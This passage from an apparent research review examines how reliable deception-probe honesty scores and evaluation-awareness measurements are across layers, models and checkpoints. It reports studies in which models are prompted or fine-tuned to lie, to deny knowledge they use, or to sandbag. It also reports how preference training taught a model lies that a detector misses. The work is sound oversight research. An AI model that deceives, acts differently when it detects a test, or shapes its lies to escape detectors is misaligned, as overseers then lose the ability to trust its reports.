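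The layer hardly matters on Llama, but on Gemma moving three layers raises the AUROC from 0.425 to 0.921. Some of that jump may come from how the procedure sets the direction's sign. If the direction ranks one dataset backwards, the procedure flips it, and the flipped direction then fails on datasets the original would have ranked correctly. On Qwen, the direction's AUROC stays near chance until 71% of the model's depth and later reaches 0.852, at a layer the researchers found only by looking through the results.

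Which method does better also depends on depth. The role-play direction beat ordinary probes trained on a single dataset at all 16 depths on Llama, but at only 9 on Mistral, 7 on Gemma and 6 on Qwen.

The effects of these choices may not show up on an easy test. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports results for probes on every layer of four Gemma 3 models, which answered factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts. The best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. It was 31% of the way through the 1-billion-parameter model, 97% through the 4-billion, 48% through the 12-billion and 44% through the 27-billion. Resampling the data gave 95% intervals for its position that covered most of the network, for example from 3% to 94% of the depth in the 4-billion model. Many layers probably did about equally well, so which one was best means little here.

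The same study asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk and formal prose. A probe at layer 27 of the largest model had a mean AUROC of 0.485 on these answers. In a later experiment, a probe at layer 34 reached about 0.92. Both probes were nearly perfect on plain text. The change of layer may not explain the improvement, because the AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model also rose between the two experiments, from 0.759 to about 0.91, and the study mentions no change of layer for that model.

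### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Researchers often scan all the layers and report the best one. This inflates the AUROC, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually highest partly by luck.

Suppose a probe carries no information and the test contains 200 lies and 200 honest answers. At any one layer, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(200 + 200 + 1) / (12 × 200 × 200)] ≈ 0.03.

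If probes on 30 independent layers all perform at chance, the AUROC furthest from 0.5 differs from it by about 0.07 on average. An evaluator who picks that layer, and reverses the probe's sign if its AUROC is below 0.5, would typically report an AUROC of 0.57.

Real layers are not independent, because each one makes a limited change to the previous layer's activations. If 30 layers behave like five independent ones, the largest departure averages about 0.05. Departures are larger in small tests. With 25 lies and 25 honest answers, the standard deviation is 0.08, and the largest departure among 30 independent layers averages about 0.19.

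Noël estimated how much picking the best layer inflated the scores in a study of evaluation awareness by Chaudhary and colleagues, who had reported the largest departure from 0.5 for each of 15 models. For the median model, the inflation made up 30% of the reported value. Subtracting it had little effect on the comparison between models, as the correlation between score and model size fell from 0.60 to 0.56.

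All of this makes the probe behind a model's honesty score look more accurate than it is, without directly raising the score. Evaluators rely on that accuracy to argue that the score is meaningful.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, built evaluation-awareness probes for 11 models and claims that the best layer for probing moves towards the start of the network as models grow. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was at 96% and 97% of the depth for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and at 2% and 3% for those with 14 and 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it was at 89% and 98% for the two smaller models and 30% for the largest. The smallest Qwen model doesn't fit the pattern, since its best layer was at 33%, and the best layers for two Llama models were near the middle.

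If the same were true of deception, reading every model at its middle layer would disadvantage some model sizes. But when Noël resampled the test questions, the best layer varied over a median of 26% of a model's layers and a maximum of 83%. The median range is too small to explain a move from 97% to 2%, though the maximum comes close. Noël concludes that the best depth may well shift with size but that this can't be established from a single best layer, and recommends reporting how often each layer ranks first across resamples.

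Evaluators can avoid the inflation by choosing the layer on one set of labelled answers and reporting the AUROC on another. They can also fix the layer in advance, as Al Zami and colleagues did with the middle layer. Fixing the layer needs no labels, but it can miss a direction that appears only later in the network, as it did on Qwen. Averaging a direction's scores over 16 layers offers some protection against a poor choice of layer. On Llama, this did better than a randomly chosen layer would on average, but it did worse than the middle layer for the directions built without labels.

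### Tokens and pooling

A reply of 100 tokens gives a probe 100 values at each layer, and the evaluator has to reduce them to one. Al Zami and colleagues tried six ways of doing this with the role-play direction at the middle layer of Llama. Each time, they set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

| Value used for each reply | Mean AUROC | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
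| Average over all tokens | 0.899 | 41% |
| Average over the highest tenth | 0.908 | 53% |
| Highest single token | 0.910 | 55% |
| First token | 0.863 | 23% |
| Last token | 0.880 | 42% |
| Token just before the reply | 0.825 | 38% |

Using the highest token score instead of the average adds only 0.011 to the AUROC, but it raises the share of lies the probe flags from 41% to 55%. The choice of tokens can therefore change a score considerably, even though it barely affected the AUROC in the analysis by Natarajan and colleagues.

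The best rule also differed between models. It was the highest token for Llama, the first token for Qwen, the highest tenth for Mistral and the average for Gemma. On Qwen, using the first token raised the mean AUROC from 0.441 to 0.675. Identifying the best rule requires the labels, so its score is inflated in the same way as the score of a best layer.

The choice of pooling method can determine whether a change in the text raises or lowers a probe's AUROC. In an experiment from September 2026, probes for Llama 3.2 3B were trained on role-played lies and then used to rank 912 existing answers to multiple-choice questions, some of them labelled as deliberate underperformance. Averaging over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.221, while averaging over the last four tokens gave 0.577. When the experimenter replaced every response with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer, the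 whole-response AUROC rose to 0.428 and the four-token AUROC fell to 0.385.

The pooling rule differed in both training and testing, so the comparison is between two different probes and doesn't isolate the effect of pooling the test answers. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had justified the labels. Still, the choice of pooling rule would have determined whether an evaluator concluded that the rewriting helps or hurts the probe.

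Details that papers seldom mention can matter as much. Noël wrote 12 implementations of one evaluation-awareness method, all consistent with its published description. They differed in which layers they took the maximum over, whether they skipped blank tokens, whether they cut off long prompts and which characters they used to end a line. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single component. At one point in the project, changing only the line-ending characters changed the sign of a main result.

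### Types of probe

Four types of probe are common, and each makes a different assumption about the activations.

- Difference in means subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and uses the result as the direction. It assumes that everything unrelated to deception averages out, and it ignores how much each number in the activation varies.
- Logistic regression looks for the weights that best predict the labels, after turning the weighted sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It assumes that a flat boundary separates the two classes. An activation can contain thousands of numbers, so many boundaries may fit a small training set equally well.
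- Principal component analysis, which follows the main directions of variation, needs no labels but assumes that deception is one of the main things that vary.
- A small neural network can draw a curved boundary. It assumes that the examples are numerous and varied enough to reveal the shape of the boundary, since it can otherwise fit quirks of the training set.

Difference in means and logistic regression can produce different probes from the same data. Suppose an activation has two independent, normally distributed numbers, a and b. In the training data, a is on average 1 higher for deceptive examples, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while b is 2 higher, with a standard deviation of 4.

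Difference in means gives *b* twice the weight of *a* because its gap in means is twice as large. With enough data, logistic regression divides each gap by the corresponding variance, so it gives *a* 200 times the weight of *b*.

| Probe | AUROC on data like the training set | AUROC if a no longer differs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | Almost 1 | 0.51 |

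Logistic regression is far better if *a* reflects deception, but if *a* reflects only the style of the training examples, the probe will perform close to chance on any new dataset without that style.

Al Zami and colleagues report that, on Llama, logistic regression probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. Their role-play direction, a difference in means, averaged 0.916 on the same kind of transfer. But the two methods used different training examples, so the type of probe may not explain the whole difference.

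The Gemma 3 study compared probe types on one set of examples. A classifier using only the first principal component had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, depending on the model. With five components it reached at least 0.91, and with 50 at least 0.99. A small neural network reached at least 0.998.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* concludes that deception is not a single direction, but this doesn't follow from these figures. Logistic regression on the full activations also uses a single direction, and its AUROC was at least 0.998 in all four models. The low figures for one component show that the direction in which the activations vary most is not the one that best separates the classes.

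The near-perfect figures also don't show that any of these probes detect lies. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. In the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models, the two checked for this, the probe separated these examples from honest ones as well as it separated real lies. It may have learned only which system prompt the model had received, and almost any type of probe will do well on a test this easy.

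### How labels return

A method can fit its direction without honesty labels but still need them for other choices, such as the layer and the sign. Canavan and colleagues tested two unsupervised methods, contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis. They used the layer where contrast-consistent search performed best on the original mathematics problems, and they chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC. Both choices require knowing the correct answers. This help doesn't undermine their main finding that the methods often fail, since the methods failed even with it. But an evaluator without labels couldn't make either choice this way and should expect worse results.

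The sign of a probe's direction can matter more than the layer, token choice, probe type or threshold. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's probe for factual lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on examples based on MASK. An evaluator allowed to flip the direction after seeing the labels would report 0.853 for the same probe and answers.

Researchers can use contrast pairs to set a direction's sign in advance, because they know which framing was deceptive. Al Zami and colleagues did this and reported AUROCs far below 0.5 as failures. The method requires that the direction means the same thing during training and scoring. Manek built each direction from the activation at a single answer token but scored new texts by averaging over all their tokens, and warns that the sign of the result therefore has no clear meaning. Manek reads the AUROC as a measure of how well the two classes separate, whichever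 one scores higher. This is not enough for an honesty score, which must also identify which answers are dishonest.

For each model, Cooney and colleagues searched over layers, three types of probe (difference in means, logistic regression and a small neural network) and other settings, and kept the combination that worked best on a labelled validation set. This set had about 3,000 answers from models told to be honest or to lie. Its questions and prompts differed from those in the final test, so the search didn't inflate the reported accuracy as picking the best layer on the test itself would.

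Whether such a score still counts as label-free depends on where the labels come from. Wang and colleagues' rule for their own tests allows labels from unrelated material, so instructed lies about trivia would qualify if the target were, for example, a model's hidden goals. The search may also leave two models with probes of different types at different depths.

### Thresholds

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a linear probe in 2025. Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold, which lowered the share of lies it caught on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

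According to the paper, a reply's score is the average of its token scores, and the threshold is the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all harmless replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded.

The correction surprisingly lowered the share of lies caught. Single tokens vary more than averages, so a threshold based on tokens should usually be too high, and correcting it should catch more lies. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why it caught fewer. Reply length is one possible reason. Suppose 98 of 100 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, with values close to 0.1, and the other two have five tokens each and average 0.7 and 0.8. Only 10 of the 19,610 tokens have high values, so the token-based threshold lies just above 0.1 and flags both short replies, a false-alarm rate of 2%. To flag only one reply in 100,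 the threshold must rise to at least 0.7, and the probe then misses every lie with a score between 0.1 and 0.7.

A threshold calculated correctly on one kind of text can still fail on another. Al Zami and colleagues set theirs on replies to ordinary instructions. As a result, their probe at Llama's middle layer flagged none of the 139 lies in a dataset of denials of knowledge, even though its AUROC there was 0.94. An honesty score based on that threshold would have counted all of those lies as honest.

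The nominal false-alarm rate of 1% didn't hold on the test datasets either. The same probe flagged 3% of the honest answers there. Another direction, which contrasts questions whose answers the model knows with questions nobody can answer, flagged 23%.

The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a model lies in 10% of its answers and these average rates apply. The ordinary probe flags 28% of lies and 3% of honest answers, so it flags 0.10 × 28% + 0.90 × 3% = 5.5% of all answers. The knowledge direction flags 34% of lies and 23% of honest answers, or 0.10 × 34% + 0.90 × 23% = 24.1% of all answers. Both thresholds follow the same 1% rule, but the first score is about half the true lying rate and the second is more than twice that rate. Most of the answers the knowledge direction flags are honest.

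Evaluators can control the false-alarm rate by using honest answers from the test itself to set the threshold, but they first have to know which answers are honest.

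## Can scores be compared across models?

A layer number or threshold that works for one model may be useless for another, because models differ in size, in activation scale and in how they receive instructions. Anyone comparing models has to decide whether to use the same settings for each model or the same procedure for choosing them.

### What differs between models

Even models in the same family differ in how many layers they have and how many numbers make up an activation. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* gives both counts for four Gemma 3 models.

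| Model | Layers | Numbers in an activation | Depth of layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 26 | 1,152 | 77% |
| 4 billion | 34 | 2,560 | 59% |
| 12 billion | 48 | 3,840 | 42% |
| 27 billion | 62 | 5,376 | 32% |

Layer 20 comes late in the smallest model and early in the largest, so probing layer 20 means something different in each. Using the same relative depth is more sensible, but the layers may still have different functions. For example, Al Zami and colleagues' role-play direction worked well in the middle layers of Llama 3.3 70B but only in much later layers of Qwen2.5 72B.

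Evaluators can't apply a linear probe with 1,152 weights to an activation with 5,376 numbers, so they have to fit a new probe for each model size.

Raw probe scores from different models are not on a common scale. Suppose that in model A, scores are normally distributed, with honest answers averaging 0, lies averaging 2, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Model B's activations are ten times larger, so with probe weights of the same size, its honest answers still average 0, but its lies average 20 and the standard deviation is 10. Both probes have an AUROC of 0.92. A shared threshold of 5 would flag almost nothing from A, but 93% of B's lies and 31% of its honest answers.

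Chat templates, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, also differ. Noël found that the largest OLMo 2 model doesn't add a special first token that the smaller ones do. An average over all tokens would include that token for some models and not for others, so Noël left it out for all of them. Gemma 2 has no place for a system prompt, so if it scores differently from Qwen2.5, the cause could be the model or the position of the instruction.

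Models also differ in how reliably they produce the behavior being tested. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* dropped a planned dataset on deliberate underperformance because the models rarely complied. Cooney and colleagues left out one of the models they had trained to lie because it didn't lie consistently enough to supply examples. If evaluators drop every model that refuses to lie, the comparison may lose some of the most honest ones.

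### How a prompt can reverse the order

Noël's experiment on evaluation awareness is the most detailed test of whether probe scores can be compared across models. Noël used 36 probe directions for each model, one for every pairing of a test framing with an ordinary-use framing, and measured how well each direction separated 400 new prompts, some from a test and some from real users. The score is the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the layer where that distance is largest, so a score of 0.2 means the AUROC there was 0.7 or 0.3.

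The next table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the 36 pairs. All three pairs use the same test framing, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching a trial. They differ only in the framing for ordinary use.

| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
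| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first framing would report that awareness grows with model size, while one who used only the third would report that it shrinks. The decline comes almost entirely from the smallest model, which scores higher than the other three, and those are practically tied. Across all 36 pairs, the largest model came first 14 times and the smallest 11 times.

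Kendall's W measures how closely a set of rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.066 for the 36 rankings of the four models. The median W was 0.740 in simulated experiments of the same shape in which the models really differed.

Noël also found that consistent differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The interaction between models and prompts was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between models and test questions. In a separate analysis, unstated implementation choices accounted for 27.5%.

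The generalizability coefficient, calculated from such shares, is the proportion of variance in reported scores that reflects stable differences between models. For a study with one pair of framings, it was 0.018, and it would rise only to 0.021 with an unlimited number of test questions. When Noël averaged each model's scores over all 36 pairs, the highest and lowest models differed by 0.023, compared with 0.102 in the scores Manek had published for the same four models.

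Comparisons between families did even worse. With Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 added, making seven models, the coefficient for comparing families on one pair of framings was 0.00002. Adding a fourth family, SmolLM2, raised it to 0.640. But all three SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so their scores may differ from the others because of size. Noël doesn't treat the higher figure as evidence of a better measurement. The jump shows that the coefficient depends on which models are included, and that an unusual group can make a weak method look reliable.

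Noël repeated the experiment on two more families.

| Family | Sizes tested | Range of correlations with size | Share of correlations above 0 | Variance due to model | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo 2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The coefficient for Qwen2.5 is slightly lower than the 0.018 above because Noël recalculated it to match the other two. In every family, the interaction with the prompt was larger than the differences between models. But the problem was much milder in OLMo 2, where larger models score higher under both framings in five of every six pairs. The results for Qwen3 barely changed when Noël used the family's other chat template.

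The main analysis does not measure honesty, and it covers only four models, too few to estimate variance shares precisely. Judging by the other two families, the 0.8% figure could be several times too low, but the conclusion about studies that use one prompt would still hold.

Chaudhary and colleagues' published comparison of 15 models from four families held up better. It found that evaluation awareness rises with model size, and this trend barely weakened when Noël corrected for picking the best layer, because picking the best layer inflated scores by nearly the same amount at every size. Noël could not apply the other checks, which would have needed the original contrast pairs and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. No one has tested whether the trend holds with different framings.

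### Detectors that work better on more capable models

Cooney and colleagues provide the best evidence that results about lying can be compared across models. They asked trivia questions of 31 open-weight models from many developers, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. System prompts told each model to be honest or gave it a reason to lie. The researchers then tested how well four detectors could distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

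- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's reasoning and answer without the system prompt and rated how likely it was that the model had lied.
- One probe read the activations during the answer.
- A second probe read the activations when the model replied to the question of whether it had lied.
- A classifier used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions.

The researchers fitted the two probes and the classifier separately for each model but kept the judge and its threshold the same. They compared each detector's balanced accuracy with the models' results on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability benchmarks. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. Four such different methods would be unlikely to show the same trend if a model's score depended mostly on how it interacted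 with a particular detector.

The ranking of individual models was much less stable. The table includes a second version of the answer probe, trained on the more varied contrast pairs of Natarajan and colleagues.

| Model | Answer probe | Answer probe, varied training | Follow-up probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
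| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

Gemma 4 31B ties for the highest accuracy of any model with the answer probe and for the lowest with the follow-up probe. Qwen 3.5 27B leads its successor by 11 points with the original training data and trails it by 10 with the varied data. Noël found the same kind of reversal, though here it concerns lies. A broad trend over 31 models can survive such reversals because they partly cancel out, but a comparison of two models can't rely on that.

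The correlation between the judge's accuracy and model capability may also come partly from whether the judge had any reasoning to read. Its accuracy was 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, and at least 0.74 on every other model in the trend. Those three models don't write out their reasoning before they answer, and they are among the least capable on the index.

The models in this experiment lied because a prompt told them to or pushed them to, so the accuracy figures measure how easily the lies were detected, not how honest the models are. Better detection can make a model look less honest. Suppose two models each lie in 20% of their answers. The first model's detector catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, so it flags 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 5% = 16% of all answers. The second model's detector catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%, so it flags 19.6%. The second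 model's measured lying rate is higher only because its lies are easier to detect. If detection improves with capability, as Cooney and colleagues found, uncorrected flag rates will tend to understate the honesty of capable models relative to weaker ones.

### One protocol for all models or the best one for each

Using a single protocol for all models makes it possible for other researchers to repeat the evaluation and gives evaluators less room to tune the settings until a favoured model wins. But the same instruction can be an easier test for one model than for another.

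*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested probes on Gemma 3 models answering in eight different styles. The mean AUROC was 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for the 4-billion, 0.609 for the 12-billion and 0.485 for the 27-billion. Deception seems to get harder to detect as models grow beyond 4 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, so the same instruction changed their text and activations more.

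The decline disappeared in a later experiment on two of the models. Probes trained on four of the styles reached 0.979 on the other four for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes the earlier decline entirely to narrow training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the two models also closed for probes trained without the extra styles. A gap of 27 points vanished when the researchers changed details of the method, and that matters more for comparing models than the cause does.

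In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) argue for adapting the protocol to each model. They also measure evaluation awareness, using questions instead of probes. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was part of an evaluation. Its score is the share of answers that say it was. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them for every model.

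Li and colleagues instead wrote or collected 20 questions and searched for the best set for each model.

1. Set aside 20% of the transcripts, with known origins, for choosing the questions.
2. Try every set of one to five questions, which makes 21,699 sets.
3. Keep the set with the highest AUROC.
4. Measure the AUROC again on transcripts that played no part in the choice.

In the final step, AUROC was 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-5.1. The old fixed questions understated the models' awareness by up to 0.08. On GPT-5.4, however, the fixed questions worked about as well as the tailored ones. When the researchers ran the search on six models, no question was selected for all six. They conclude that a fixed set works well on some models and badly on others, and that nobody can know in advance which.

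This argument is strong for a capability. If a model can tell tests from ordinary use under at least one fair wording, it has the ability, so the highest score is the right one to look for. The argument doesn't apply to honesty, because honesty is a tendency. A protocol that maximised each model's honesty score or lying rate would show the models at their best or worst, but it wouldn't measure how often they lie in normal use.

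Evaluators can still tune the detector for each model, as long as they tune it to separate known lies from known honest answers and not to produce a particular score. Cooney and colleagues did this when they searched over layers and probe types with the same labelled questions for every model. The settings differ between models, but the search and the rule for choosing the best settings are the same. However, if evaluators change the pressure prompts, which give the model a reason to lie, from one model to the next, they change what they are measuring.

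### Who writes the scored text

A probe can score text that each model has written, or one fixed set of texts given to every model. Fixed texts prevent differences in length, style, topic and sampling temperature from affecting the comparison. But the score describes how a model processes lies it didn't write, and a model might represent such lies very clearly without ever producing one.

Self-written text has the opposite problem. Li and colleagues measured how much a text's author can affect its score. They collected coding conversations from six models and had each model judge about 50 conversations from every author. The author's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like ordinary use. The models showed little preference for their own family's text, so the effect comes from the author rather than from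 a match between author and judge.

The researchers also replaced up to the last nine messages in a conversation with new ones written by the judge. The original author still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance. In a further analysis, they attributed most of the effect to writing style and less to the tasks that users had set. They recommend that each model judge text from its own family, because a mixed collection can change the ranking. Where such text is scarce, they rescale the scores for each family of authors and give the rescaled values a weight of 10%. In a check on six models, this moved the results somewhat closer to those from text by each model's own family.

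Li and colleagues were studying the reader, so they could hold the author's style constant. This is harder for honesty scores because they measure the author. If a judge or probe mistakes a terse style for evasion, every terse model will look less honest, and switching to self-written text won't remove the error.

A crossed design can at least show whether a difference in scores comes from the answers or the probes. Suppose two models each write a set of answers, and evaluators run each model's probe on both sets. The figures are invented and show the share of answers each probe flags.

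| | Text by model A | Text by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on model A | 30% | 18% |
| Probe on model B | 28% | 16% |

When each model reads its own text, A scores 30% and B scores 16%. Of this 14-point gap, 12 points come from the text and 2 from the model reading it. The evaluators would then know that the answers themselves differ, and could check a sample by hand to see whether A lies more or only writes in a way that the probes misclassify.

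Models may also be tested on different questions. Cooney and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, since a model can't lie about something it doesn't know. A more knowledgeable model is therefore tested on more of the difficult questions. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing models only on questions that all of them can answer correctly, though this makes the test smaller and easier.

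### Moving a probe from one family to another

A single probe that worked on every model would remove one source of differences in scores. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to build such a probe by describing activations by their similarity to shared reference points.

1. Run the same 48 neutral texts, called anchors, through every model.
2. For a new answer, calculate the cosine similarity between its activation and the activation for each anchor, 65% of the way through the model. Each answer becomes a list of 48 numbers, whatever the size of the model.
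3. Rescale the lists separately for each model so that they have the same average and spread.
4. Fit a linear probe to one model's lists and use it on another's.

Cosine similarity doesn't change if all of a model's activations become ten times larger or rotate together, so the second step removes two of the obstacles to comparing models. Nyoma tested the method on three small models from different families, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B, with honest answers and role-played lies about 24 facts. Probes trained only on other models reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98 on the target model, with a mean of 0.933. The mean was 0.821 when the target model's lies also came from a different kind of prompt, a bluffing game.

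These figures may partly reflect prompt length, because the instructions to lie were longer than the honest prompts. Nyoma added meaningless filler to the honest prompts to make the lengths equal. Probes still transferred between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. But the AUROC of the Qwen2.5 probe on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning it ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so the failure may be a side effect of the control. Either way, with prompt length controlled, the evidence for transfer between families comes from one pair of models.

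The third step also removes information that an honesty score depends on. Suppose one model lies in 10% of its answers and another in 60%. If evaluators rescale each model's answers to the same average, much of the difference between the models disappears, and a shared threshold may flag similar shares of both. Nyoma didn't face this problem, because every model contributed equal numbers of lies and honest answers. To compare lying rates, evaluators would have to rescale with the average and spread of a fixed set of reference texts instead.

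### Scores that depend on the other models

Some scores have no meaning for a single model. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a method called peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest reports from people when nobody can check the answers. Several models answer the same question, and another model, the expert, estimates how probable each answer is. The expert can be small and weak. A model earns points if seeing its answer helps the expert predict the answers of the others:

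score of model s = Σ [log P(answer of t given answer of s) − log P(answer of t)],

where the sum runs over the models t in the panel and, if there are several, over the experts.

Suppose an honest answer raises the probability of another honest answer from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers that of a false answer from 0.2 to 0.1. The honest answer then adds log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 to the score for each honest model in the panel and log(0.1/0.2) = −0.69 for each deceptive one. Counting only the three other models, an honest model scores 2.75 if all of them are honest, but the same answer scores −0.47 if two of them are deceptive.

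Qiu and colleagues found this dependence in an experiment with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, some of them instructed to deceive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three. With a much smaller expert, SmolLM 360M, honest copies still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The choice of expert also mattered in a panel of one honest and one deceptive copy of Qwen2.5 7B. The honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert from the same family, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

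Peer prediction has a theoretical guarantee that other honesty scores lack. If all the models and the expert start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can gain by being the only one to deceive. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. This guarantee concerns the incentives of models that try to maximise the score or that developers train on it. It doesn't imply that the score ranks existing models by honesty. Peer prediction also rewards informative answers, and larger Llama 3.1 models tended to score higher across the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions. A gap between two models' scores can therefore come from knowledge as well as honesty.

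Qiu and colleagues describe the scores as relative and suggest combining many comparisons into a rating like the Elo system in chess. Such a rating would still depend on which models are in the panel. Evaluators who add a new model have to recalculate all the scores, and they can't merge results from two panels unless some models appear in both and behave the same way in each.

### When a ranking or a level can be compared

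A ranking requires less than a comparison of levels, but it still has to meet several conditions.

1. The evaluators measured all the models under the same set of prompts, and any settings that differ come from one selection procedure with the same data.
2. The order stays the same under other reasonable prompts, or the average gap between two models is clearly larger than the uncertainty that comes from how the gap changes between prompts.
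3. The detector works about equally well on each model for the kind of lie in question, or the evaluators have corrected for the difference.
4. Refusals, evasive answers and missing beliefs count the same way for every model, and the order doesn't depend on that rule.

Noël's Qwen2.5 scores don't meet the second condition. The third can't be assumed, because Cooney and colleagues found that a detector's accuracy rises with the model's capability.

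A statement such as "model A lies in 20% of its answers and model B in 10%" compares levels, so a change that affects all models equally still matters. For example, a harsher pressure prompt may double every model's lying rate without changing their order. Both models must therefore have faced the same prompts, and the percentages apply only to those prompts. In Noël's main analysis, the generalizability coefficient was 0.014 for levels and 0.018 for rankings. The coefficient for levels was lower because it also includes shifts that all models share.

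The share of flagged answers must also correspond to a share of lies. If evaluators know how often the detector catches lies and how often it flags honest answers, they can estimate the lying rate:

lying rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of lies caught − false-alarm rate).

For the two models that each lied 20% of the time, this gives (16% − 5%)/(60% − 5%) = 20% and (19.6% − 2%)/(90% − 2%) = 20%.

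The correction is accurate only if the rates that go into it are accurate. Suppose the second model's detector catches 90% of lies told on instruction, but only 60% of lies the model learned in training. If all the model's lies were learned in training, the detector flags 13.6% of the answers, and the formula gives a lying rate of 13% when the true rate is 20%. To get the right rates, evaluators need labelled examples of the same kind of lie from each model, but they usually use an indirect score mainly because they lack those examples.

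## Can scores be compared across checkpoints of one model?

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some stage of its training. Developers compare checkpoints to find out whether a round of training made the model more honest, but training can also change a score in ways that have little to do with honesty. Comparing checkpoints does avoid some problems of comparing different models, because two checkpoints normally have the same layers and equally long activations. Layer 20 is at the same depth in both, and a probe fitted to one will run on the other without conversion.

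### Three reasons for a score to move

Suppose a checkpoint tells customers that a heater is safe but calls it a fire hazard when asked neutral questions. If the model's honesty score rises after more training, there are three possible reasons.

1. The behaviour changed. The model now warns customers about the hazard.
2. The elicited belief changed. The model still tells customers that the heater is safe, but it now gives the same answer to the neutral question.
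3. The representation changed. The model says and believes what it did before, but a probe of its activations no longer picks up the belief.

Only the first is the improvement developers want. The second is ambiguous. If the model now believes that the heater is safe, it is honest but misinformed. If it has learned to deny the hazard to everyone, it lies more widely than before and scores better as a result.

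Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to assume that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, one model replied that it had no such information, but it used feminine forms when asked to translate a first-person sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. A researcher who relied on a neutral question would have recorded the denial as the model's belief. The translation task avoids this problem because the model uses the belief without being asked about it.

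Scores based on answers have a further problem, because training can change how a model lies and so how many of its lies the judge recognises. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences between truthful and deceptive answers. The simulated labeller usually preferred a lie if a lie detector had missed it. The researchers used two judge prompts to measure deception on 200 test questions.

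| Judge prompt | Original model | Trained model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or truthful | 23.5% | 57.5% | 34 points |
| Deceptive, ambiguous or truthful | 30.0% | 74.0% | 44 points |

A person labelled the answers on which the two prompts disagreed, without seeing either verdict. These labels matched the three-way prompt's verdict in 15 of 27 cases for the original model and in 28 of 33 for the trained one. The trained model often left out the damaging fact or played it down, and the judge tended to label such answers truthful when given the two-way prompt. Both prompts show a large increase in lying, but a judge that misses this new kind of lie underestimates the increase.

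### Keeping the old probe or refitting it

Evaluators who use a probe can either freeze it, applying it unchanged to every later checkpoint, or refit it on each one.

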